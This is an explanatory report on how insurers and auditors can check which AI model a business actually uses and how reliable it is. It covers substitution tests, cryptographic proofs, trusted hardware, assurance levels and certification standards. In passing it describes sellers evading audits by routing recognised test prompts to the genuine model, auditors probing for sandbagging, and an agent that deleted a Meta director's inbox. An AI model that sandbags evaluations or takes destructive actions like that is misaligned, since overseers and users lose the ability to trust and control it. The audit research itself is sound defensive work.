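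A test's power is its chance of catching a real difference. Gao and colleagues measured a median power of 77.4% against compressed models and models with a hidden watermark. The test was much weaker against the mildest compression, to 16 bits per weight. In the summer of 2024 they tried it on 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models, using a stricter 1% false-alarm rate, and 11 of the services differed from the weights Meta had released. Each audit cost less than $1. Perplexity's version of one small Llama model was about as far from Meta's original as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was. (Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, whose services all passed. The researchers disclose this and state that they showed the results to none of the companies before publication.)

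The model in use can word its answers differently from the audited model without giving worse answers. On a set of programming problems, the size of the difference in wording explained only about 40% of the variation in the accuracy gap. An insurer that learns of such a difference has reason to test again for the failures its policy covers.

### Sellers who try to pass the test

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examines whether buyers can detect a dishonest seller. Asking the model what it is doesn't help much, because the seller can instruct it to give another name, and models rarely know their own size or compression. Programs trained to recognise a model's writing style did no better than chance at telling compressed models from the originals. Model Equality Testing had some success when a large model was fully replaced by its 8-bit version. But when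 only 20% of the answers came from the compressed model, the test detected the substitution about 5% of the time, which is no better than its false-alarm rate. A seller could therefore save money by using the compressed model for one request in five, with little risk of being caught by this test.

A seller can also recognise test prompts that are always fragments of Wikipedia and use software to send them to the genuine model. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, therefore use ordinary user messages and send each one to the service only once. They send the same message 100 times to their own genuine copy. They score every answer by how far down the copy's list of likely next words each of its words appears, then rank the service's answer among the copy's 100. If the models are identical, the service's answer is equally likely to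 land anywhere in the ranking, so over 100 messages the ranks should spread evenly. Too many ranks at one end suggest a different model.

Zhu and colleagues scored each test by its statistical power, averaged over every share of swapped answers from none to all. On 4-bit versions of three small models, their test scored 0.39 to 0.64, and Gao and colleagues' test scored 0.21 to 0.63 with the same number of requests. Both did poorly against 8-bit compression, scoring at most 0.16. Hidden instructions that made a model ignore its safety training were far easier to detect, and Zhu and colleagues' test scored at least 0.86 on them.

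The older test also raised an alarm about one hosting company because its service dropped the space at the start of each answer. When the researchers restored the space, the alarm rate fell from 100% to 21%. An insurer that relied on the first result to refuse a claim would have done so because of a missing space.

Failing to detect an 8-bit version may not matter much for everyday errors. In Cai and colleagues' experiments, 8-bit versions scored almost the same as the originals on most standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. The retailer's bookcase advice could still get worse, because a failure that occurs once in a million conversations could become several times more common without changing any of these scores.

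Most of this work needs a genuine copy of the model, which rules out closed models such as Claude and GPT. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the developer's own service instead, to check relays, which are companies that resell access to many developers' models. The test relies on the fact that language models pick some options more often than others when asked to choose at random. An auditor asks five simple multiple-choice questions, such as picking a number or a colour, 1,000 times each on the developer's service and 50 times each on the relay. For each question, a chi-squared test, the textbook method for comparing two sets of counts, shows whether the choices differ by more than chance would explain. A further formula combines the five results so that a large difference on one question can count heavily.

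The researchers tested the method on 16 models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. For the four models they studied most closely, it was correct more than 99.5% of the time. An audit of 250 requests cost between $0.003 and $0.048, plus at most $0.96 for the reusable reference answers.

The method also raised an alarm every time the researchers kept GPT-6 Sol but gave it a persona, a long introduction or a preference for certain options. Every shop's agent has its own standing instructions, so the retailer's auditor would have to put the questions directly to the rented model without them, or give the reference model the same ones. The five fixed questions are also easy for a dishonest relay to recognise. The researchers acknowledge this and have not yet tested the method against relays that look for the questions. Zhu and colleagues' test is much harder to spot, but it doesn't work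 on closed models.

Model substitution does happen, at least among disreputable sellers. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied unofficial resellers that offer leading models cheaply or in countries where the developers don't sell them. Of 24 services from three popular resellers, 11 failed an identity check. On a set of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% through the official service and about 37% through each of the three resellers. The researchers caution that an identity match is probabilistic, and that a service that passes once may later change. Fifteen of the 17 resellers they found were run by individuals who gave no clear identity, so an underwriter may get some warning from the name on the retailer's invoices.

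### When the developer is the only source

If the retailer rents a closed model directly from its developer, nobody else has the weights, so the auditor has no independent source of answers known to come from the genuine model. The auditor can only compare the service's current answers with its earlier ones, and has to save a set of answers during the audit because nobody can collect them later. This comparison can reveal a change since March, but it can't show that the model in March was the one in the developer's safety report.

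Chauvin and colleagues have made this kind of monitoring very cheap. At temperature zero, the setting where a model always gives its most likely answer, a short prompt normally produces the same first word every time. For a few prompts, however, two words are almost exactly tied, and the model sometimes gives one and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change to the weights usually breaks the tie. The auditor tries many short prompts three times each and keeps five whose answers vary. The auditor records 50 answers to each of the five, then asks each one three more times at every later check. If one of the two words stops appearing, something has probably changed.

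The researchers checked 53 commercial services daily for 23 days, and eight changed for a sustained period. Together AI's change log confirmed one of these changes, in which the company had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different, larger one. Hourly checks would cost about $0.52 per service per year. The services were among the cheapest on the market, though, and about a quarter of the services in a larger survey had no usable prompts. After a change, the prompts may stop working and the auditor may need to find new ones. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes a system that avoids this by using the same fixed prompts for every model.

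Contracts may be a bigger obstacle than cost. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine developers had terms that forbid or could discourage independent testing. Cohere's terms ban benchmarking outright, while the other five use broader language about competing products. Those broader clauses probably matter less to the furniture retailer, which is checking its supplier rather than competing with it, than to a rival AI company or a testing firm. The retailer would still be wise to get written permission.

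### Detecting a rise from 1% to 2%

A tie-breaking prompt can show that the model has changed, but not whether it now makes more mistakes. To find that out, the auditor has to measure the failure rate again. Suppose the agent mishandled 1% of complaints in March, and the insurer wants an 80% chance of noticing if the rate has doubled to 2%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The number of tests needed in each period is

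n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.98) / (0.02 − 0.01)² ≈ 2,300

The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The second bracket measures how much the two results vary by chance, and the divisor is the square of the rise. At two cents per conversation, a new round costs about $46. An auditor who ran only 300 tests in each period would detect the doubling about one time in six.

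Running more tests in the first round reduces the number needed later. If the auditor ran 10,000 tests in March, about 1,700 in June are enough. Using the same complaints both times also helps, because differences between complaints then cancel out, as long as the developer hasn't trained the model on them in between. An insurer that cares only about increases could use a one-sided significance test, which requires about 1,800 audit tests in each period instead of 2,300.

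Changes in rare failures are much harder to detect. To notice a doubling of the retailer's wrong refunds, from one conversation in 10,000 to two, the auditor would need about 235,000 tests in each period, more than all the conversations the agent has in a year. For dangerous bookcase advice, which occurs in one conversation in a million, the auditor would need about 23.5 million. A change in the model can therefore double the retailer's largest expected loss, and nobody could measure the increase by sampling.

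An auditor can use cheap change detection to decide when to pay for the larger test. The retailer could check the model every day for a few cents a month and rerun the 2,300 complaints only after an alarm. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti and Oyinloye (2026) propose that deployers go further and refuse an update until it has passed tests for each type of risk. In a first trial across several model versions, these tests revealed declines that did not show up in overall scores. But a deployer can refuse an update only if the developer lets customers stay on the old version for a while.

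### Proving a score without handing over the model

The methods described so far try to infer from the answers which model is running. A cooperative developer could instead prove it while keeping the weights secret. The developer first publishes a hash of the weights, a short string that a standard formula computes from them. Nobody can feasibly work out the weights from the hash or find other weights with the same hash, so publishing it commits the developer to one particular model.

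The developer then needs a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of showing that a calculation is correct without revealing its secret inputs. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, built a system that produces such proofs for many kinds of model. Software translates the model's calculations into a form that the proof method can handle, and generates one key for making proofs and another for checking them. The developer runs the model on the test questions and, for each one, produces a proof that weights with the published hash produced that output from that input. Anyone with the checking key can verify the proofs and add up the score. The developer can also merge the proofs so that outsiders see only the score, not the individual answers.

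The proof establishes that the committed model produced the stated answers to the stated questions, but not that the questions were a good test. In the basic scheme the questions are public, so a developer could train a model on them, commit to it and prove an excellent score. The proof also does not cover filters or standing instructions unless the developer includes them in the calculation.

The proofs also don't show which model answers customers. To address this, South and colleagues let a customer who doubts an answer challenge it by sending it back with the question. The developer then has to prove that the committed model would have given that answer. Challenging answers at random gives a statistical guarantee. If the committed model would not have given 1% of live answers, 300 random challenges would expose at least one of them about 95% of the time (1 − 0.99^300). If a different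 model wrote an answer that the committed model would also have given, the answer passes the challenge.

The computation required has kept the technique to small models. The researchers demonstrated it on image classifiers and on small language models such as nanoGPT, an imitation of OpenAI's old GPT-2. A language model needs one proof for every token it writes. If the retailer's agent answered 2,000 test complaints with 200 tokens each, the developer would need 400,000 proofs. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that took 41 minutes to prove a single prediction by a small image classifier. At that speed, the 400,000 proofs would take one computer about 31 years. Proof methods have become faster since, and the developer can make many proofs at once and deliver them after the customer has received the answer. But in 2025 Cai and colleagues still described the computation needed for large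 language models as substantial. Proving one disputed answer of 200 tokens takes much less computation than proving a whole audit, so challenges to individual answers may become practical first.

### Audits inside trusted hardware

Secure chips offer a kind of proof that takes less computation. Some processors can set aside a sealed area, known as a trusted execution environment or enclave. The chip encrypts the enclave's memory, so that even the computer's owner can't read or alter what happens inside. The chip also holds a secret key that never leaves it, which it uses to sign a statement of which software the enclave has loaded. This is one form of attestation, and anybody who trusts the chip's maker can check the signature.

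Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed an audit around such an enclave.

1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test program and the questions.
2. The enclave starts, and a signed statement shows the auditor and the developer which software it is running.
3. The auditor sends in the tests and the developer sends in the model. Both use encryption that only the enclave can undo, so the auditor never sees the weights and the developer never sees the questions.
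4. The enclave runs the tests and releases a single score.
5. It signs a statement that links the score to the hashes of the model and the tests, and a public log records the statement.
6. For live use, the developer loads the model into an enclave again. This enclave checks the model's hash against the log, and signs each answer together with the customer's question and the audit score.

After the first five steps, an insurer that trusts the chip knows what score a particular model got on a particular set of tests. The sixth step links that model to live traffic, but only for answers that come with a signature. If the developer audits its model in an enclave and then serves customers from ordinary computers, the insurer can't tell from the audit which model customers get.

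Keeping the questions secret is an advantage over public test sets because the developer can't train on them beforehand. The quality of the test still depends on the auditor, and a score from 500 carelessly prepared questions is nearly worthless even if it is authentic.

The largest model that Schnabl and colleagues ran was an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1, compressed to 4 bits per weight. Their enclave had no graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that normally runs language models. It generated 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on an ordinary GPU, and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the GPU's $0.12. If the retailer's 2,000 test complaints came to a million tokens, the audit would take about six days and cost $58. That is slow but affordable for an annual audit, but the enclave is far too slow and expensive for serving customers.

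GPUs with built-in enclaves can run a protected model with a slowdown that customers would hardly notice. Cai and colleagues ran a similar 8-billion-parameter Llama model on an Nvidia H100 with and without this protection. The protected version handled about 3% less text per second with 64 requests at once, and about 15% less with a single request. Schnabl and colleagues thought that a production version of their full audit on such GPUs could, at best, reduce the overhead to about five times the cost of normal use. They also pointed out that the protection could not yet extend over several GPUs, which excluded models too large for one.

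A developer may audit a compressed copy of a model but give customers the full version. The protocol can prove that the compressed copy came from the full model, but not that the two behave alike. In Schnabl and colleagues' tests, the compressed model answered 51.4% of general-knowledge questions correctly and the full model 58.9%. An insurer should therefore ask whether the hash on an audit statement belongs to the model that customers use or to a compressed copy.

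The guarantee also depends on the chip's maker, which in this prototype was Amazon. Researchers have found several ways to attack enclaves, such as watching for traces that calculations leave outside the sealed area. The signed statement includes the enclave's software version so that users can stop trusting a version once somebody finds a flaw in it. Running the same audit on chips from two makers protects better against a false score, but it gives thieves two places to steal the weights from.

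Even a fully attested model is only one part of the retailer's agent. The enclave's signature covers only the model it loaded, not the returns page, the refund tool or the retailer's own filters. The retailer could deal with these more simply by recording a hash of every document, instruction and tool setting on the day of the audit and again whenever something changes. Its insurer could then see which parts had changed since March, although it would have to trust that the agent used the recorded files.

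In August 2026 none of the nine developers in Abraham and Bucknall's survey let customers check which model had answered them. Outsiders had to rely on the developer's word or on an auditor allowed to examine the systems on site. Some hosting companies gave customers more information. Together AI stated how far it compressed each model, and Replicate labelled every version with a hash of its contents and kept old versions available. The retailer could record Replicate's hash on the day of the audit and request that version for the rest of the year. It would still have to trust Replicate to run the requested version, which a signature from an enclave would confirm.

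## What an audit report or certificate assures

Even if the retailer can keep the same version of its model all year, its insurer will rarely see the tests themselves. It will usually see a document instead, and businesses use the word "audit" for several very different kinds of document.

### Three documents with one name

Suppose the retailer sends its insurer three documents. The first reports the results of the 3,000 test complaints. It covers one system in one configuration, and an underwriter can use it to bound the failure rate. The second is a certificate that the agent's controls meet a published standard. Before issuing it, an auditor checks, for example, whether somebody reviews large refunds and whether the logs show that the reviews took place. The third is an opinion on the developer as a whole, covering how it decides to release a model, guards the weights and responds to incidents.

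Researchers have mostly studied audits of an organisation's processes separately from audits of its technology. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, combine the two in a set of interview questions and scoring grids, which they tried on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's system for allocating housing assistance. They don't try to show that good processes cause good results, because that would take long studies in many fields. An underwriter may reasonably expect fewer failures from a company with good controls, but a certificate about controls doesn't provide a number for calculating the premium.

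A correct report can also mislead. Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error to treat a finding about one part of a company as a finding about the whole. An auditor might find a developer's flagship model well controlled while the retailer rents a cheaper model that nobody examined. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window may still carry them out in small steps once it has tools. A developer may run a secure service for customers but store its weights carelessly, and a thief who copies the weights can run the model without the filters.

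### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for audits of leading developers. Each level describes how sure the auditor can be of a conclusion, so an auditor could find, with high assurance, that a company's safeguards are very poor.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor takes on trust | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of a model, with filters on or off, plus word probabilities, written reasoning and a few internal documents | Most of what the company states about itself | $300,000 to $600,000 |
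| 2, moderate | Months; some of the model's internal signals, samples of logs and training data, records of decisions, staff interviews | The parts sampled are typical, and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years; weights, training data, and any system, decision or member of staff | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
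| 4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections, several separate audit teams | Nobody has found a completely new way to cheat, or a flaw in well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

A typical level 1 conclusion is that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At level 2, an auditor might report that it reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that the company followed its release procedure for one model. Even at level 2, the auditor could easily miss a secret training run or a long-running effort to hide something.

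In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues called level 1 the peak of current practice. Most outside evaluators tested a model once and rarely looked at how the company was run, so most of their work would have fallen short of level 1. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risk, and the researchers count that review among the first audits to reach level 1. Under some other industries' standards, a level 1 engagement would not count as an audit.

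Brundage and colleagues expected level 2 to become feasible by mid-2026 if companies invested in standard methods and ways to protect trade secrets. It would help with two of the insurer's problems, because the auditor would look for sandbagging using the model's internals and would use statistical signatures to check that customers get the audited model.

Levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible, mainly because an auditor would have to show that the company had left nothing important out. An employee can switch off a safety feature in a moment or carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick. To rule out a hidden training run, the auditor has to do the technically difficult work of accounting for how the company used its computing power. These levels also need continuous monitoring, and giving the auditor more access increases the risk of leaks. The researchers thought level 3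 might be ready in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, but only if large investments began soon.

Two of the paper's many authors work for AIUC and several others work for organisations that test models, so some of them would gain from more demand for audits. The levels are still useful to an underwriter because they require the auditor to state what nobody checked. Even a level 1 audit wouldn't make sense for the retailer, whose ordinary errors cost an expected total of only $410,000 a year, but a developer can spread the cost of an audit over thousands of customers.

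### Findings that lapse

Most audit reports stay in circulation until somebody replaces them. Brundage and colleagues propose that a finding remain valid only while its assumptions hold. Each certificate would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and the way customers reach the system, and define which changes are large enough to matter. After such a change, the certificate would be flagged or downgraded until an auditor had reviewed it.

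For the retailer, the conditions might be a dated model version, a refund tool capped at $100 and a particular returns page. If the retailer raised the cap to $1,000 in June, the March findings on refunds would no longer apply, but a finding that the agent keeps customers' addresses private might still hold.

Different findings would need different schedules. Auditors could review slow-changing matters, such as who has the authority to stop a release, once or twice a year. A new model or a serious incident would trigger a separate review, and software would continuously monitor the system's everyday behaviour. Similarly, an aviation organisation has to apply to amend its approval if it changes so much that it no longer meets the requirements.

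It is hard to decide which changes to a model should cancel its certificate. If each of DeepSeek's ten releases in 19 months had done so, a business using that model name would have lost its certificate about six times a year, usually for no good reason. If only large changes counted, a small update that doubled the rate of dangerous bookcase advice would leave the certificate in force. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreed threshold for AI, whereas financial auditors have long had thresholds for how large an error matters.

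### AIUC-1 and ISO/IEC 42001

The furniture retailer is more likely to come across AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents that AIUC launched in 2025. It has 51 requirements, with 65 mandatory and 65 optional controls, according to the sales listing for Cabahu's *axigetik*, a service that helps companies meet the standard. The requirements cover data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. In the version that LatticeFlow publishes, one control calls for qualified third parties to attack the system with hostile inputs, and another calls for safeguards against outputs that copy protected works.

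A company first decides what the certificate will cover. Schellman, the first firm authorised to audit against the standard, describes the remaining steps. AIUC's staff help the company close any gaps. AIUC then tests the agent for invented answers, leaked data, unsafe use of tools and harmful outputs. Finally, an auditor weighs the evidence and decides whether the company conforms. The process takes roughly four to ten weeks, according to *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide from Fin, which sells customer-service agents. The certificate is valid for 12 months, provided the agent undergoes technical testing at least every three months.

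Other firms have joined as auditors. BSI, the British standards body, audits companies' policies and operational controls for the scheme. Sensiba, which has provisional accreditation, reports that auditors review production code, configuration and logs, and that an agent is tested with thousands of hostile prompts before it gets a certificate.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, covers the organisation rather than the agent. This management-system standard sets out how a company should assign responsibility for AI, assess risks and correct mistakes. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues class it with guidance that organisations mainly use internally, although outside bodies also certify companies against it. ISO/IEC 42006 has set rules for those bodies since 2025. The rules cover auditors' skills, independence and confidentiality, according to *New standard for firms certifying AI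 management systems* by ICAEW, the English accountants' institute.

A retailer could earn an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate without the auditor testing its AI agent on any customer complaints. If the agent often granted wrong refunds, the auditor would mainly check whether staff recorded the errors and acted on them. Schellman, which certifies companies against both ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1, presents AIUC-1 as the technical complement.

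### What a certified agent can still get wrong

AIUC-1's tests are an advantage over a check of documents, but even thousands of prompts give limited evidence about each risk when they are divided among many. The 5,835 tests of ElevenLabs' voice agents averaged about 417 per category. Even if the agents had passed every test and the tests had been independent, the rule of three would only support a failure rate below about 0.7% in each category, and only for the kinds of prompts the testers used.

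Quarterly testing leaves gaps too. The retailer's agent handles about 50,000 conversations in three months. If an update the day after a test caused wrong refunds in 1% of conversations, the agent would make about 500 mistakes before the next test, costing $250,000.

The certificate may also belong to the vendor, in which case the auditor examined the vendor's agent, probably before the retailer added its own returns page, instructions and refund tool. An outdated returns page would make the agent give wrong answers, however well it had done in the audit. An underwriter should therefore ask whose system the certificate covers and request the test results behind it.

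Claims data could eventually show whether certified agents cause fewer losses. In a 2026 submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, AIUC suggested classifying AI incidents by criteria that include the configuration affected and the control that prevented or limited the loss. Such records would show which of the 130 controls are worth paying for.

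### Who pays, who sets the scope and who insures

The company under audit usually chooses and pays the auditor. Brundage and colleagues want fees that don't depend on the result, but they don't think this is enough, because an auditor may still hope for next year's contract. They cite Enron and Wirecard as warnings of what can happen when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. In other fields, a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees counts as a threat to the firm's independence. This rule would be hard to meet in an industry with so few large companies. A firm that audited only six leading developers, for equal fees, would get about 17% of its fees from each.

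The researchers also want lead auditors to hold no shares in the companies they audit. Many of the people who best understand the most advanced models do hold such shares, so the proposal would let them work on parts of an audit if they disclosed their holdings. At level 3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay the auditor, but Brundage and colleagues don't settle who.

A company can also get a favourable report by narrowing the audit's scope. If the retailer orders an audit of order tracking alone, the auditor may truthfully report no serious problems without examining refunds. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own methods, widen the scope when they find something, and list every exclusion with its reason. If a company refuses access without a good explanation, the auditor should count the refusal against it, as financial auditors already do. Underwriters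 would benefit from reading the list of exclusions before the conclusions.

Unusually, AIUC not only writes the standard and arranges insurance but also helps applicants close gaps and runs the technical tests. Schellman makes the final decision and states that it acts only as an independent assessor, never as an adviser. But much of its evidence about the agent's behaviour comes from tests run by AIUC, which has just helped the applicant prepare. Brundage and colleagues want a strict boundary between auditing and consulting.

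The main defence of having one company both test and insure is Trout and colleagues' argument that insurers pay for their own misjudgements. An insurer also wants to find problems before it sells the policy, and a company that does both can use what it learns from claims in the next quarter's tests.

This argument is good for the losses that the policy covers but weaker for other harms. If the agent wrongly refuses refunds and most customers give up without complaining, the insurer loses nothing and has little reason to test for wrongful refusals. An insurer considering AIUC's test results could also ask what share of each claim AIUC pays.

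### What governments now require

Until recently, outside audits of AI developers were voluntary and fairly rare. On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a single page of voluntary commitments with four layers of control: safeguards on the models, an internal team to check them, an external auditor or evaluator, and oversight by a board committee. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it names no common auditor or testing method.

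The accord had no dates until December 3, when the companies agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by December 31, 2026", according to a White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The auditors have no deadline to finish, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The companies also have until January 31, 2027, to put minimum internal standards in place, so an auditor may start work a month before there are any to check. The retailer's insurer may soon learn that the developer of the retailer's model has an auditor, but it can't count on seeing a report.

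Illinois has gone further with a binding law, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed in July 2026. It requires large developers to commission an independent audit every year from January 1, 2028. It applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 calculations. California and New York have similar safety laws without an audit requirement. Advocates had pushed for one in both states, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

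Under the Illinois law, the auditor judges whether the developer has met its legal duties, chiefly to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Wrong refunds and a falling bookcase are far below that threshold. These audits could give an insurer useful evidence of how disciplined a developer is, but not of how often its model misleads a furniture shop's customers.

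Neither the accord nor the Illinois law specifies a level of access. The Illinois law entitles the auditor to "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published. It doesn't mention queries, weights or training data, so an auditor might complete the work from documents and interviews without testing the model. The law doesn't require a stated assurance level, but the report must describe the audit's method and the kind of information the auditor reviewed. That would give an underwriter much more information than a label such as "white-box audit".

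The Illinois law addresses some conflicts of interest. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the findings. But the developer still picks and pays the auditor. It also redacts the report before publishing it, though it generally has to describe and justify the redactions. The state's attorney general also receives the redacted version. Brundage and colleagues propose that the auditor confirm that a public summary is fair, which the law does not require.

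A developer that skips the audit faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The first penalty is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company the law covers, and about what Brundage and colleagues expect a level 2 audit to cost. Fear of bad publicity may be a stronger incentive to comply.

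### Evaluators on the premises

The Illinois law lets a developer insist that the auditor read sensitive material on its premises, without removing notes or copies. Working on site can be a compromise between querying the model from outside and receiving a copy of its weights. Brundage and colleagues describe several ways to arrange it. The auditor can use a monitored laptop owned by the developer. Different auditors can examine different parts of the company, so that none sees everything. Companies negotiating a merger already let a "clean team" study confidential files in a sealed environment and keep its members out of decisions where the knowledge would create a conflict.

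With on-site access, an evaluator could check things that no number of queries can establish, such as which version of a model answers customers' requests, whether the software treats the auditor's accounts differently and where the developer got the books it used for training.

Evaluators can also be embedded, staying for months or years and watching the company make decisions. Brundage and colleagues' level 3 works this way, with continuous access to internal messages about safety. An auditor who visits once a year might read in a file that the developer postponed a release until the tests were complete. An embedded evaluator could see whether a manager had shortened the tests so that they could be completed.

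The longer evaluators work at a developer's site, the more likely they are to see things as its staff do. Brundage and colleagues suggest cooling-off periods before people move between auditors and developers. Because the evidence stays on site, an underwriter receives the evaluator's conclusion but can't check the work. The evaluator's independence therefore matters even more than it does for test results that somebody else could rerun.

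Secure chips may eventually let auditors do some of this work remotely. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried PySyft, which uses enclaves on Nvidia chips to protect both the model and the tests, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

The retailer can offer on-site access to its own part of the system with just a desk and a login. Its auditor would probably learn more about which mistakes customers report from a week with the logs and the complaints staff than from another 3,000 invented complaints.

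## What an underwriter can check and price

The underwriter who reads the retailer's audit report has to decide whether to accept the risk and what to charge. Besides a failure rate, the underwriter needs to know how much the retailer uses the agent, what the agent can do without approval, what a mistake costs, who checks the agent's work and what records it leaves.

| Fact | Testing from outside | What the applicant can document | What the applicant can only assert |
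|---|---|---|---|
| Use and volume | Shows what the agent offers, but not how many customers use it | Conversation logs; the developer's bills | Next year's volume and uses |
| Authority | A tester can ask for a refund above the limit | Tool settings and account permissions | That nobody will raise the limit during the year |
| Failure rate | Measures common failures in the kinds of conversation tested | Complaints, corrected refunds, earlier test results | That very rare failures are as rare as the applicant believes |
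| Severity | Red-teaming can show the worst the agent will do | Order values, refund limits, contracts, past claims | Little, though nobody knows what a court would award for a new kind of harm |
| Human checks | A tester can see whether a large request goes to a person | Review records, including how often staff overrule the agent | That reviewers read what they approve |
| Logging | Almost nothing | Sample conversations, traced from question to refund | That nobody will delete or edit records after a loss |

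Of the factors an underwriter prices, only the failure rate depends much on the closed model. The retailer holds most of the evidence for the others and can show it to an underwriter without the developer's permission.

### Checking the applicant's answers

The developer's bills are a useful check on volume because the retailer doesn't write them. Suppose the logs show 200,000 conversations a year of about 5,000 tokens each, or about a billion tokens in total. If the developer billed for two billion, the retailer may be using the model for something it left off the application. Trout and colleagues would base premiums on usage as well as revenue or headcount. They report, from their partners' experience, that usage typically jumps when a company moves from a trial to full operation.

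To judge an agent's authority, the underwriter can apply what Trout and colleagues call the rule of two. An agent should have at most two of three powers: processing messages from people it can't trust, reading private data, and communicating externally or making significant changes. The retailer's agent has all three, since it answers strangers, looks up orders and issues refunds. A fraudulent message could therefore lead straight to a payout. The retailer could remove one power by having a person approve each refund, and the underwriter could confirm this from the tool settings.

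Approval records alone don't show whether human reviewers catch mistakes. If staff approved 10,000 refunds last year and overruled none, either the agent was nearly perfect or staff weren't checking. To find out, the underwriter could ask the retailer to plant 20 wrong refunds in the queue. If the reviewers catch all 20, they probably miss fewer than about 14% of mistakes like those. Trout and colleagues recommend a related method, chaos testing, in which testers deliberately introduce faults, such as false data from a tool, and watch whether anything stops the error.

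The underwriter can check the logs by picking 20 refunds from the retailer's accounts and asking for the conversation, instructions and tool calls behind each. This check is useful because agents can leave poor records. *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, by the actuary Li, cites an agent that deleted the inbox of a director at Meta. Reconstructing what the agent had done and why was not straightforward.

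Underwriters have seldom asked for such evidence. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, quotes a 2025 survey of 144 participants in the Lloyd's insurance market, whose answers were "informed by views and opinions rather than data in most cases". Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of the Lloyd's underwriters thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately. In a separate survey of businesses, only one in five reported mature governance of autonomous agents. The questions differed, and underwriters may have turned away the worst applicants, so the gap between the two results is only a warning sign.

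### What a failure costs

Severity depends mostly on what the deployer connects the model to. A wrong refund costs $500 at the furniture shop and could cost $20,000 at a company that fits kitchens, even if both rent the same model. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* gives the example of an agent writing to a file, which is harmless for an analyst with read-only access, costly at a software company and potentially catastrophic in a system that moves money.

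Existing claims are a better guide to severity than to frequency. If a customer follows bad advice and a bookcase falls on them, the injury costs about the same whether a chatbot or a shop assistant gave the advice. Trout and colleagues similarly argue that a chatbot that copies protected text exposes a company to much the same legal risk as an employee who does so.

CSIS is more pessimistic. It attributes losses ranging from 812 Canadian dollars for Air Canada to $1.5 billion for Anthropic to a single failure, the confident generation of false content, and concludes that a premium for such a risk is a guess. But that range mixes different kinds of loss. The Anthropic settlement concerned pirated books, and another example, a $25 million loss at the engineering firm Arup, was a fraud in which criminals impersonated executives. An underwriter who prices only refunds and furniture advice at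 one retailer faces a much narrower range.

The underwriter should also read the retailer's contract with its developer, because it may limit how much the insurer can recover if the developer caused the loss. CSIS reports that OpenAI's standard terms cap its liability at the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months, and that other developers offer comparable terms. If the retailer pays $40,000 a year, such a cap would limit recovery to 2% of a $2 million bookcase claim. Several developers make an exception for intellectual-property claims and agree to protect their customers against them.

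### The price of 3,000 clean tests

If the chain of shops has an agent that handles 2 million conversations a year and passes all 3,000 tests, the agent's failure rate could still be as high as 0.1% by the rule of three. At that rate, it would issue 2,000 wrong refunds a year. At $500 each, the chain would lose $1 million.

That is close to the worst loss consistent with the tests, and an insurer that covers many such chains cares more about the average. To estimate it, an actuary can start with a prior, a statement of which failure rates seemed plausible before testing, and update it with the results. A common choice when little is known is the Jeffreys prior, named after the statistician Harold Jeffreys. For tests with two outcomes, it works like adding half a failure and half a success to the count:

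(0 + 0.5) / (3,000 + 1) ≈ 0.0167%

This gives 333 wrong refunds a year, or about $167,000, a sixth of the upper bound.

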